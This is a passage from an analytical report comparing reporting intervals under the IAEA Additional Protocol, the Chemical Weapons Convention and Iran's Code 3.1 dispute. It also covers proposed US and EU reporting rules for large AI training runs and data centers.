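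The agreement is conditional because, under the group's procedure, no state is committed to any part of the report unless all of them adopt the whole. Disputes over other sections remained open when the session closed. The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If the group adopts the report, the recommendations go to the next review conference, in 2027.

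## Yearly for sites, quarterly for exports: the IAEA Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol requires yearly updates and quarterly export reports. The standard text is the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997). Article 2 lists what a state must declare, and Article 3 sets the deadlines for those declarations.

### What is due, and when

| Information | Deadline |
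|---|---|
| First declaration of research, sites, manufacturing, mines, uranium and thorium stocks, and plans | Within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force |
| Updates to that declaration | 15 May, for the previous calendar year |
| Large exports and imports of unrefined uranium or thorium for non-nuclear uses | 15 May, for the previous calendar year |
| Exports of specialized equipment and materials (Annex II) | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |
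| Confirmation of an import that another state has reported | Within 60 days of the IAEA's request |

The first declaration includes a map of every nuclear site, with a description of each building. It also covers government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium processing to the treatment of spent fuel, even when the research uses no nuclear material and ordinary safeguards would miss it. For private research in the most sensitive areas, a state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to find out about it.

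A yearly update filed on 15 May covers a year that ended 135 days earlier, so its information is between 135 and 500 days old. The maximum age is 455 days under the CWC and 470 under the BWC, which makes the nuclear regime's yearly information the oldest of the three. The information in its quarterly export reports is between 60 and 152 days old.

The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) encourages states to file early, partly because IAEA staff otherwise face "a sudden flood of data on 15 May". An update needs to contain only the entries that have changed, and the IAEA assumes that the rest are still correct. The OPCW once interpreted omissions in the same way, and its inspectors arrived at plants that no longer had anything to declare.

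*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reproduces the outline that IAEA staff gave negotiators in 1996. In it, the staff said that almost all the information was subject to change, so they foresaw yearly updates. They described the whole package as a balance between the value of more information and the cost of regularly providing and using it. That is a reasonable argument for periodic updates, but it doesn't explain why the period should be a year.

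The closest equivalent to the CWC's forecast is a general plan for the next ten years of nuclear development, which states also update yearly. It is much looser, with no required quantities, and covers only plans the responsible authorities have approved. In the IAEA's sample forms, the fictional country of Ruritania first declares a plan for three reactors, then cuts it to two in its next update and names the site. These plans help the IAEA judge whether later purchases make sense, but there is no yearly production figure to compare with a forecast.

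### The two annexes

Annex I lists 15 activities, nearly all of which involve making nuclear equipment or materials. They include making rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, making zirconium tubes for reactors, and building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control. Each year, a state declares the "scale of operations" at every location that does any of these activities.

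The phrase "scale of operations" was a compromise. Earlier drafts asked for each location's production and capacity. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States argued that a factory producing far less than it could might be a sign of undeclared work. Germany replied that order-of-magnitude estimates would be enough to show this, and Brazil wanted to drop the figures altogether. The negotiators settled on the phrase without discussing what it meant, and agreed only that the data need not be precise.

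Annex II lists equipment and materials for nuclear use, from complete reactors to individual pumps. For each export, the seller's government reports the item's identity, the quantity, the date, and the place in the receiving country where the buyer intends to use it. A centrifuge rotor tube can come under both annexes, because the factory that makes it appears in a yearly update and the tube appears in a quarterly report if it goes abroad.

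Reporting thresholds for some materials weaken the quarterly schedule. Exports of nuclear-grade graphite must be reported only when they exceed 30 tonnes to one country in any 12 months. A company that ships 9 tonnes a quarter to the same buyer doesn't pass the threshold until the fourth quarter, so the first shipment could be nearly a year old before it has to be reported.

### Why exports are on the faster schedule

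The quarterly rule is older than the Protocol. In February 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, IAEA staff proposed that states report their inventories, production, imports and exports of sensitive equipment. Canada, Japan and the United States objected to some or all of this. In May the staff proposed a narrower plan under which all states would report exports and imports within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The IAEA's board turned the plan into a voluntary scheme in 1993, and the Protocol later made export reporting binding.

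Regular reporting leaves out imports because many countries had no import licenses for such equipment, so their governments had no ready record of what arrived. The European Community suggested relying on exporters and letting the IAEA ask the receiving country to confirm a delivery. When negotiators returned to the subject in 1996, this was the middle position between several states that wanted to delete import reporting altogether and Austria, which wanted importers to explain where and how they would use each item.

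Having the exporting government report sales also made for a better check. A government with a secret program will leave its purchases out of its own declarations, however often they are due. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) reports that yearly inspections missed nearly all of Iraq's secret program. But the program depended on foreign equipment, and the sellers had records of what they shipped. Once the exporting government reports a sale, the IAEA can check whether the importer left it out of its declarations.

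Equipment in transit justifies a shorter reporting interval than buildings, which stay at their declared addresses, though Article 3 does not explain why the interval is a quarter. Centrifuge parts can reach the buyer within weeks and then move somewhere else, and they become harder to trace the longer the IAEA waits to hear of them. Quarterly reports also take fairly little work, because exporters already keep shipping records and most countries export few such items, if any.

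Another advantage is that the exporter must report the goods wherever they are going. Goodman and Stern point out in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that a report can reveal purchases by a country that has no Protocol of its own. The IAEA may have little other information about the equipment in such a country.

However, the system would have caught only part of what Iraq bought, because Iraq also imported dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The first drafts of the Protocol would have required reports on these, but Annex II covers only items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. The reports also depend on the seller's country having a Protocol and enforcing it. If two countries both want to hide a shipment between them, neither will declare it.

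### Following one shipment

Suppose a company ships 24 reactor control rods abroad on 12 January 2026, and both countries have a Protocol in force. The quarter ends on 31 March, so the exporting government's report is due by 30 May. If the government reports on that date, the IAEA learns of the shipment 138 days after it left. For a shipment that left on 31 March and was also reported on that date, the delay would be 60 days.

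The report gives the manufacturer and the address where the buyer intends to use the rods. IAEA analysts compare this with what the receiving country has declared about its reactors, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its manufacturing and its ten-year plans. If the address is a declared power station that uses rods of this kind, the shipment is consistent with the declarations. Article 4 bars the IAEA from verifying declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it will probably do no more than this paper comparison.

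Suppose instead that the address belongs to an engineering firm with no declared nuclear work. The importer's latest yearly update, filed on 15 May 2026, covers 2025, so it would not normally mention the rods. The next is due on 15 May 2027, 488 days after the shipment and 350 days after the exporter's report. Even then, the importer doesn't have to list the rods as an import. They would show up only if they changed something else the importer must declare, such as the contents of a building on a nuclear site.

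The IAEA therefore asks the importer to confirm the delivery. If it sends the request on 15 June, the answer is due by 14 August. The importer must give the date the rods arrived and where they are, or state that it has not received them.

| Date | Event | Days since shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | The rods leave the exporting country | 0 |
| 30 May 2026 | Deadline for the exporter's report | 138 |
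| 15 June 2026 | The IAEA asks the importer for confirmation | 154 |
| 14 August 2026 | Deadline for the importer's answer | 214 |
| 15 May 2027 | Deadline for the importer's yearly update on 2026 | 488 |

If the importing state confirms receiving the rods, the IAEA can seek access under Article 5 to the location the state identified, usually with 24 hours' notice. It normally has to give the state a chance to explain the discrepancy first. If the state denies receiving the rods, the IAEA can still ask to take environmental samples, such as dust or soil that might contain traces of nuclear material, at a location it chooses.

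At seven months, this process is far too slow to intercept a shipment and is better suited to investigating a pattern of purchases. According to Goodman and Stern, export reports and other trade data have occasionally helped the IAEA establish when an activity started or stopped, and some of those timelines contradicted what it had heard from other sources. They don't say how often this happened or which countries were involved.

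### The chain behind one report

In the United States, NRC's *§ 110.54 Reporting requirements* gives exporters until 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October to report the previous quarter's Annex II shipments. They send their forms to the Commerce Department. According to NRC's *Additional Protocol*, the government then compiles and reviews the declarations, and Congress reviews them before they go to the IAEA.

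If an American company had exported the control rods in the example, it would have had to report them by 15 April, 15 days after the quarter ended. The government would then have had 45 days to report the export to the IAEA. For the yearly update, companies must file by 31 January, which leaves the government 104 of the 135 days between the end of the year and the IAEA deadline.

Companies therefore account for only about a quarter of the filing lag in either case. To meet a shorter deadline, most of the speeding up would have to come from the officials who check and approve the forms, at least in a country organized like the United States. The American process may be slower than most. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, the United States can withhold information of national security significance, so its officials have an extra reason to read everything before it leaves the country.

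Elsewhere, the harder task may be finding out who has something to declare. Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017), in *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, give the example of a country that accounts carefully for the fuel in its research reactor but doesn't know about a university laboratory working on the fuel cycle, or a private firm making components. They recommend that officials search company websites, news and scientific journals for such activities, and suggest checking the news weekly and the journals once a year.

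Exporters are easier to find, provided the country licenses the trade. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, expected export controls to be a side benefit of the Protocol. Goodman and Stern recall him saying in 1997 that it would oblige states to have some form of export control, if only to know what was crossing their borders.

### Punctual reports from an old list

A government can meet every quarterly deadline and still leave out important exports, because Annex II is out of date. The Protocol's drafters copied it from a list that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, was using in the mid-1990s to control its members' sales. The group has revised its list regularly since then, adding items and changing the scope of others. When Goodman and Stern reviewed the Protocol's two annexes in 2023, 26 years after the IAEA's board approved the Protocol, nobody had formally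 proposed amending either one.

Suppose the group added a new type of enrichment component to its controls in 2010. A member would need to consider the nuclear risks before licensing a sale, but if Annex II didn't cover the component, the Protocol wouldn't require the member to tell the IAEA about it. The member could leave it out and still submit a complete report on time. Goodman and Stern expect the problem to continue and perhaps accelerate as countries take up small modular reactors and other new designs.

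Annex I has another kind of gap. IAEA staff originally wanted it to cover the production of tritium, which can boost the power of a nuclear weapon, as well as beryllium, boron-10 and enriched lithium, but the negotiators could not agree on these and left them out. The chair encouraged states to provide such information voluntarily and reminded them that they could amend the list later.

The negotiators tried to make the annexes easy to update. Several governments wanted any change to require approval by each state or a vote by the full membership, but the final text lets the IAEA's 35-member board amend the annexes on the advice of an expert group open to every member state. The change binds everyone four months later. The procedure was supposed to be routine, but it now looks like a major undertaking because the first revision would have to cover decades of changes at once.

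Goodman and Stern suggest starting with the old voluntary scheme, which has its own list and update procedure. Willing states could begin reporting the newer items, much as they did in 1993 before reporting became mandatory. But the scheme has nearly lapsed. In 2022, 35 states and the European Union were nominally taking part, but few states had submitted reports.

### Setting the interval by the danger

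The IAEA's best-reasoned intervals are for inspections under the older safeguards agreements, not the Protocol. In these inspections, inspectors check a country's nuclear material itself. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, soon enough for governments to respond. How soon depends on the conversion time, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

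| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as pure, unused compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

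An earlier edition of the glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recommends that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The reasoning can be put in the same terms as the age of a declaration. If inspectors come every *T* days and need *L* days to reach a finding, material that disappears just after a visit can stay missing for *L* + *T* days before anyone knows. For the warning to arrive in time:

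*L* + *T* ≤ conversion time

Inspectors therefore need to check separated plutonium far more often than low-enriched uranium. This is the strongest case in any of the three regimes for matching frequency to risk. The interval is based on an estimate of how long the harmful step would take, so anyone who wants a different interval can dispute the estimate. The yearly cycles of the CWC and BWC have no comparable basis.

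The Protocol's declarations do not follow this rule. A uranium mine and a centrifuge workshop have the same 15 May deadline, though the workshop is much closer to a weapon. The yearly updates would be too slow to serve as an alarm for any material in the table, because they can come up to 500 days after a change, which is longer than even the slowest conversion. The export reports, which can come up to 152 days after a shipment, would be quick enough only for some low-enriched and natural uranium.

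That comparison is a little unfair, because the declarations mostly describe equipment, buildings and plans. Someone who buys centrifuge parts still has to build a plant and enrich uranium in it, which usually takes years, so a report that arrives after five months can still be useful. The conversion times are also worst-case figures, for a country that already has every facility it needs, has tested the process and has finished all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Few countries are close to that position, and inspecting all of them as if they were is expensive.

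The IAEA can inspect certain facilities less than its standard criteria require if the country has a Protocol in force and the agency has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in it. At the end of 2024, 75 of the 137 countries with both agreements had qualified, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA bases its finding of no undeclared material or activities partly on the Protocol's declarations, so even infrequently updated declarations can reduce how often inspectors need to visit.

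## Reporting when something changes

Yearly and quarterly reports leave gaps of months. Both the CWC and the nuclear safeguards system fill some of these gaps with event-driven updates, such as notice of a new production run or of a decision to build a plant.

| Event | When the notice is due | Regular report that also covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity added to the yearly forecast (Schedules 2 and 3) | At least 5 days before it begins | Yearly |
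| New Schedule 1 facility, or a planned change to an existing one | At least 180 days before | Yearly |
| Transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical between countries | At least 30 days before | Yearly |
| Change in the riot control agents a country holds | Within 30 days after | None |
| Further processing of certain nuclear waste | At least 180 days before | Yearly, but only for waste that has moved |
| New nuclear facility, under the current rule | As soon as the government decides to build it or authorizes construction | Yearly, if the country has an Additional Protocol |

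### Which changes count under the CWC

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* applies the five-day rule to any activity "additionally planned" after the forecast. It doesn't define what makes an activity additional, so the CWC's parties adopted a separate decision on this in May 1997.

Under that decision, as OPCW explains it, a government must give notice when an undeclared plant is about to pass the declaration threshold for a Schedule 2 chemical. It must also give notice when a declared plant adds another Schedule 2 chemical, or starts a new type of activity with one it already handles. The same applies to any increase over the forecast quantity, and to a change in timing if production will start or end outside the three-month window in the forecast. For Schedule 3, where governments report quantities only in broad bands, an increase requires notice if it moves the plant into a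 higher band. Governments can report a new owner, name or address in the next regular declaration.

The imaginary plant from the earlier sections met three of these conditions at once when its operator started a second reactor in May 2026. The plant was about to exceed its forecast, pass the inspection threshold and produce outside its declared window.

Governments must report increases, but they don't have to report when a Schedule 2 or 3 plant stops. In 1997 the parties recommended that governments report this voluntarily. A review conference later asked the OPCW's governing council to consider making it compulsory, but by 2008 the council had not taken up the question. The 2008 review conference asked for a standard form instead, and using it is still voluntary. Knowing when a plant starts matters more for detecting weapons production than knowing when it stops, but inspectors can waste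 visits on closed plants if nobody reports the closures.

Changes to a Schedule 1 facility have a reporting lead time of 180 days. The OPCW advises governments to give the full notice before they change a facility's operator, add or remove a room, put up walls, upgrade the air handling or install major equipment, especially a reaction vessel larger than 5 litres. If a broken vessel is replaced with a similar one, the government can wait to report it until the yearly report, because breakages can't be predicted six months ahead. Closing a facility also requires notice, and governments have a reason to file it promptly, because the facility remains subject to declarations and inspections until 180 days after the OPCW receives it.

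The sending and receiving governments must both notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border. If a government gives only a vague date, such as the second quarter of the year, OPCW staff count the 30 days back from the first day of that period.

A country may report a change in its riot control agents after the change has happened. *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) explains that a report is required when the types of agent a country holds change. The declaration identifies each chemical but gives no quantities, so a country could double its stock of CS gas without having to report the increase.

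### Notice before reprocessing waste

The Additional Protocol uses the same 180-day lead time for some nuclear waste. Plants that recover plutonium from used reactor fuel leave a little of it in their waste, and the IAEA stops applying safeguards to some of this waste because the concentration is so low. If a country later plans to separate elements from the waste, it must tell the IAEA 180 days before it begins. It doesn't have to give this notice if it only repackages the waste, or prepares it for storage or disposal without separating anything.

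In an IAEA sample form, the fictional country of Ruritania gives notice on 2 May 2002 that it will start recovering plutonium from a tank of liquid waste on 30 November, 212 days later. The tank holds 180 grams of plutonium, about 2% of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The Protocol requires advance notice of this step, which would make the plutonium usable again. If Ruritania only moved the waste to another building, it could report the move afterward in its next yearly update.

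### Code 3.1: the decision to build or the arrival of uranium

The best-known dispute over an event-driven rule is about when a country must tell the IAEA that it is building a nuclear facility. The rule, Code 3.1, is in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical document that accompanies a country's safeguards agreement. It sets the deadline for giving the IAEA design information, which describes the facility and its equipment. The IAEA uses this information to plan its safeguards and checks it by visiting the site.

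The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives the wording of both versions of the rule. The original required design information "normally not later than 180 days" before the facility was due to first receive nuclear material. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's board approved a modified version, under which a government must submit design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorizes construction, whichever is earlier. It must then add more detail as the project develops.

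Suppose a plant takes five years from the decision to build until the first uranium arrives. The original version lets the government wait about four and a half years before reporting the plant, while the modified version requires it to report when it decides to build.

The original trigger was reasonable if safeguards were meant only to account for nuclear material, because an empty building contains none. The arrival of uranium is also a physical event that inspectors can check. But a plant that is 180 days from receiving uranium is nearly finished, which leaves other governments little time to respond if they suspect its purpose.

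### Fordow

Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified version and returning to the original. The IAEA replied that a country could not change its Subsidiary Arrangements without the agency's agreement, and that the safeguards agreement had no procedure for suspending them.

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. The plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France accused Iran of having built it in secret. Inspectors who visited in October found construction well advanced, but no centrifuges in place. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007 and expected to start operating it in 2011.

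| | Original version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Event that sets the deadline | Arrival of nuclear material, planned for 2011 | Decision to build, in the second half of 2007 by Iran's account |
| Design information due | July 2010 at the earliest | Second half of 2007 |
| Disclosure on 21 September 2009 | At least nine months early | About two years late |

Both sides could therefore accept Iran's dates and still disagree about whether it had broken the rule. In November of that year, the IAEA concluded that Iran had not met its obligations, because the modified version had never stopped applying.

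The dates were also in dispute. The IAEA had information that design work on Fordow began in 2006, when Iran still accepted the modified version. If Iran had already decided to build the plant by then, it reported the plant late even if its 2007 suspension was valid. But a government can have a plant designed before deciding to build it, and that decision may be only a conversation or a signature, which inspectors cannot observe.

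### The dispute up to 2026

Iran resumed applying the modified version in 2016, under its nuclear deal with six world powers, and stopped on 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified version.

Since then, the IAEA has had to follow Iran's plans for new reactors through the website of the country's atomic energy organization and officials' public statements. In November 2023, for example, an Iranian vice president said that excavation for one reactor's main building would start within days. In February 2024, the IAEA listed the start of construction at Darkhovin as a breach of the modified code, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Darkhovin Nuclear Power Reactor Another Blemish on Iran's Safeguards Compliance*.

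Changes to existing plants can cause the same kind of dispute. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, quotes an IAEA complaint that Iran made a "substantial change" to Fordow's design, related to producing highly enriched uranium, without telling the agency in advance. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization called the complaint incorrect.

The most serious recent case began on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Officials said they had already begun equipping a third enrichment site, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. If that site was the Isfahan plant, Iran had probably decided to build it some time before declaring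 it.

The IAEA planned to inspect the plant the next day but cancelled the visit when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. Seventeen months later, inspectors had still not been inside. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran has said that the plant was attacked, but the IAEA cannot confirm this without knowing where the plant is. The agency has offered to start by examining the design information in Tehran.

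The attacks also triggered Iran's duty under its safeguards agreement to report "without delay" on the damaged facilities and the nuclear material in them. It had not done so by June 2026, and the IAEA could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was, including an estimated 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%.

Iran argues that the attacks, and threats of more, have made normal safeguards impossible. Stephanie Liechtenstein's Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) describes Iran's refusal to discuss resuming inspections in these conditions. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the vote was mainly about access to the bombed sites and missing reports on nuclear material, and that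 the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the decision.

### The case for event-driven notices

Event-driven rules require no work when nothing happens. If a country has *N* sites and reports on each *k* times a year, it files *N* × *k* declarations. If it reports only changes, and each site averages *e* reportable changes a year, it files *N* × *e* notices. The event-driven rule produces fewer filings when *e* is smaller than *k*.

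Sites may file far fewer reports if they report only when something changes, rather than every quarter. If Britain's nine Schedule 2 declarations each came from a different site, quarterly reporting would produce 36 declarations a year. If a third of those sites made one reportable change each year, reporting only changes would produce three notices. The reduction disappears in a sector where each site changes every few weeks, unless the rule ignores small changes.

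When something does change, the report arrives soon afterward. A notice in early May 2026 would have revealed the imaginary plant's expansion about six months before the November forecast did.

Unlike a report on past activity, advance notice also lets inspectors see a site before the activity begins. The 180-day rules allow plenty of time for this, but the five-day rule allows very little because inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site. The five-day notice still lets the OPCW adjust its inspection plans for the rest of the year.

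Notices are also easier to read, because each one identifies a change that officials might otherwise have to find among dozens of unchanged entries in a yearly return.

### Who decides that the event has happened

Reporting changes works only if everyone agrees on which event triggers a report, and Code 3.1 shows how difficult that choice can be. An early event, such as a decision, gives the most warning but is hard for outsiders to date. Outsiders can more easily confirm a later event, such as a delivery of uranium, but it gives less warning. The modified code reduces the problem by also counting formal authorization of construction, which tends to produce a document.

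Numerical thresholds are clearer. The OPCW's 5-litre threshold for reaction vessels is one example, and the EU's AI Act gives companies two weeks to notify regulators once a model meets a computing threshold. But a threshold also shows an operator how much it can do without reporting. A Schedule 1 laboratory could add several 4-litre vessels and argue that none of them was major equipment.

The government that has to file a report is usually the first to judge whether the event that triggers it has occurred. If it wants to delay, it can say that it is still studying a project, much as it can decide under the BWC that a disease outbreak isn't unusual enough to report.

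The absence of a notice is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose that 20 of 100 plants make a reportable change in a year and governments report half of those changes. Of the 90 plants without a notice, 10 have changed, or one in nine. If governments report 18 of the 20 changes, only two of the 82 plants without a notice have changed, or one in 41. The absence of a notice is reassuring only if most governments report reliably, and it is almost no evidence about a government that intends to hide a change.

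Poor reporting by honest governments also makes cheating harder to spot. Tanzman and Kellman warn that when many countries file late or inaccurately, evidence of a serious violation can be "lost in the noise". Late notices under the five-day rule are so common that a missing one is weak evidence of bad intent.

### How a regular report catches a missed notice

A yearly report limits how long a missed notice can go undetected. For a chemical plant, the two kinds of filing should add up:

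forecast for the year + increases notified during the year ≥ output reported after the year

If the reported output is higher, a notice is missing, as with the imaginary plant's extra 21 tonnes. The maximum delay is then 455 days, as it is for the CWC's yearly reports. That is slow, but without a regular report the delay would have no limit. No regular report is required for riot control agents, so if a country has not updated its list for 20 years, the OPCW cannot tell from the country's filings whether it still holds the same agents or has forgotten the rule.

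Comparing notices with yearly declarations also reveals events that never took place. Governments sometimes notify the OPCW of a Schedule 1 transfer, then cancel or postpone it without saying so. The transfer is missing from the next yearly declaration, and OPCW staff have to ask whether it happened. Transfers are the best-covered event in the CWC because both governments give notice beforehand and report afterward, so the OPCW would miss a transfer only if both governments left it out both times.

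This check works best when the regular report restates everything. If an update lists only changes, as the Additional Protocol allows, an official who overlooks a change during the year can overlook it again in the update, and the check will then find no discrepancy.

Regular reports are much better at catching changes a government forgot to report than changes it is hiding, because the same government writes both the regular reports and the notices of change. But they still make concealment harder, because a government with a secret plant has to leave it out of every declaration.

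Iran did not have to do this at Fordow or Isfahan. It applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from December 2003 but stopped in February 2006, before the date it gave for its decision to build Fordow. It stopped again in February 2021, the same month it abandoned the modified code. After each stop, the IAEA received no yearly updates on Iran's nuclear sites and ten-year plans, so Iran could keep a new plant secret without filing a false update.

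## Schedules proposed or tried for AI compute

The United States and the European Union have drawn up reporting deadlines for companies that run large data centers or train large AI models. Researchers have drafted others for states to follow under a future treaty. Most of these schedules have not been put into practice, and few include a reason for the interval chosen.

### Quarterly notices in the United States

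An executive order of October 2023 required the US Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed permanent quarterly reporting in a draft rule (Federal Register, 2024).

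Companies would have had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. They would also have had to report acquiring or developing a cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second (about 101,000 H100-equivalents), if its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits a second. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds.

Notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, 15 days after each quarter ended. American exporters of nuclear equipment report to the Commerce Department on the same four dates. Each notice was to cover the quarter just ended and anything planned for the next six months. The CWC also requires both reports and forecasts, but annually. Because each forecast covered six months and a new one was due every three, a planned purchase would normally appear in two forecasts before the company reported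 it as completed.

A company planning to take over a new cluster on 20 August would list the purchase in April and again in July, then report in October that it went ahead. Each notice would be an email identifying the activity. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the questions arrived on 1 May, the answers would be due by 31 May, 81 days before the purchase. But if the company decided to buy the cluster only on 20 July, its first notice would be due on 15 October, 56 days after the purchase. The draft had no equivalent of the CWC's five-day notice for activities planned after a forecast.

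BIS gave companies 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to answer a follow-up question. The OPCW's council urges governments to send a first reply within 90 days. A national regulator can set shorter deadlines because it deals directly with companies under its own law, while the OPCW has to wait for a ministry that may be waiting for a company.

The draft was better suited to following AI development than to keeping an inventory of compute. Under the executive order, companies were to report the location and total computing power of each large cluster, but the topics BIS listed for its detailed questions were training, the protection of finished models, and safety. The list was open-ended, so BIS could have added location and capacity. Companies also had to report acquiring a cluster, but the regulation did not list selling or dismantling one as a reportable activity, so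 a count based on these notices would have added new clusters without removing those sold or dismantled.

### Affirming that nothing has happened

Once a company had reported an activity, it would have had to write to BIS every quarter. If it had nothing more to report, it would have sent an "affirmation of no applicable activities". After seven of these in a row, it could have stopped until it had a new activity to report. For example, a company that filed its last notice in April 2025 would have sent affirmations in July and October 2025, four times in 2026 and in January 2027.

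For 21 months after a company's last activity, the affirmations would have let BIS tell whether the company had nothing to report or had failed to reply. But the duty to affirm applied only to companies that had already filed. If a company crossed a threshold for the first time and didn't report it, BIS could not have told it apart from companies that had never come near the threshold.

BIS was also inconsistent about what a company would affirm. Under the regulation, the company affirmed that it had no reportable activity, which is a nil declaration. In the accompanying explanation, BIS described a notice of no "additions, updates, or changes" since the last report, which is a "nothing new to declare" return. A company halfway through a long training run could truthfully send the second statement but not the first. If some companies had followed the regulation and others the explanation,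 BIS would have received similar emails with different meanings.

### Why quarterly, and what became of it

BIS briefly explained that quarterly notices would provide timely information, and that regular dates would help companies plan and reduce their burden. These are fair reasons for regular reporting, but they would support reporting every two or six months about equally well. BIS invited comments on the frequency and on alternatives. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared this equally, each would spend about 83 hours a quarter.

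President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. This removed the instruction that the draft rule was written to carry out, and the quarterly notices never began. BIS carried out only one part of the plan, the January 2024 survey.

### Reporting in exchange for chips

In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule on exports of AI chips. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule capped the number of chips most countries could receive. The cap could rise if computing providers met security standards and agreed to "stringent reporting rules", or if the country reached an understanding with the US government. Companies would therefore have had a commercial reason to report, which is probably a stronger incentive than any in the three treaty regimes. The nearest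 equivalent there is the lighter inspections that the IAEA can offer.

The incentive had no time to work because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. BIS would not enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. The department planned to replace the rule with one for sharing AI technology with trusted partners.

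BIS submitted a final rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). According to its official summary, the rule would have rescinded "portions" of the January 2025 changes, so the formal rescission apparently remained unfinished. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the withdrawn draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. An administration official called discussions of the proposal preliminary.

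### Two European deadlines

The EU has a yearly deadline for data centers and an event-driven one for AI models. They come from separate laws with different purposes.

Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year, the same deadline the Additional Protocol sets for yearly updates. The directive's threshold is a tenth of the 5 megawatts suggested for a simple treaty list of data centers. It exempts data centers used only for defense or civil protection.

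The reports include a site's installed IT power, floor area, and energy and water use, but not the number of AI chips. They could still help check a declaration of compute. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them running at full power need about 7 megawatts before counting the rest of the servers. A site with 2 megawatts of IT power cannot run that many at full power. High IT power is much weaker evidence that a site has many AI chips, because a site with 20 megawatts might use most of it for ordinary computing.

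The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the act's computing threshold for systemic risk. The threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American one. Developers must give notice without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. The act's preamble considers early notice reasonable because developers allocate computing power to a training run in advance, so they can tell before the run finishes whether the model will meet the threshold.

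This trigger is easier to verify than Iran's decision to build Fordow, because allocating thousands of chips to a project leaves records, but it still depends on what a company knew and when. The notice also covers a model, not the data center that trained it, so a company could double its computing capacity without having to notify the Commission under this rule, as long as it trained no new model above the threshold.

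### Treaty proposals that leave the interval open

Researchers have borrowed from older treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft that takes some of its principles from the CWC and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Much of the later work focuses on what states should declare and how others could check it, and less on how often they should declare it.

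*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. In one, inspectors record the unique identifiers of the chips at a site and compare them with the declared inventory. Inspectors might visit periodically, stay permanently or arrive at short notice, but the paper sets no interval for updating the inventory.

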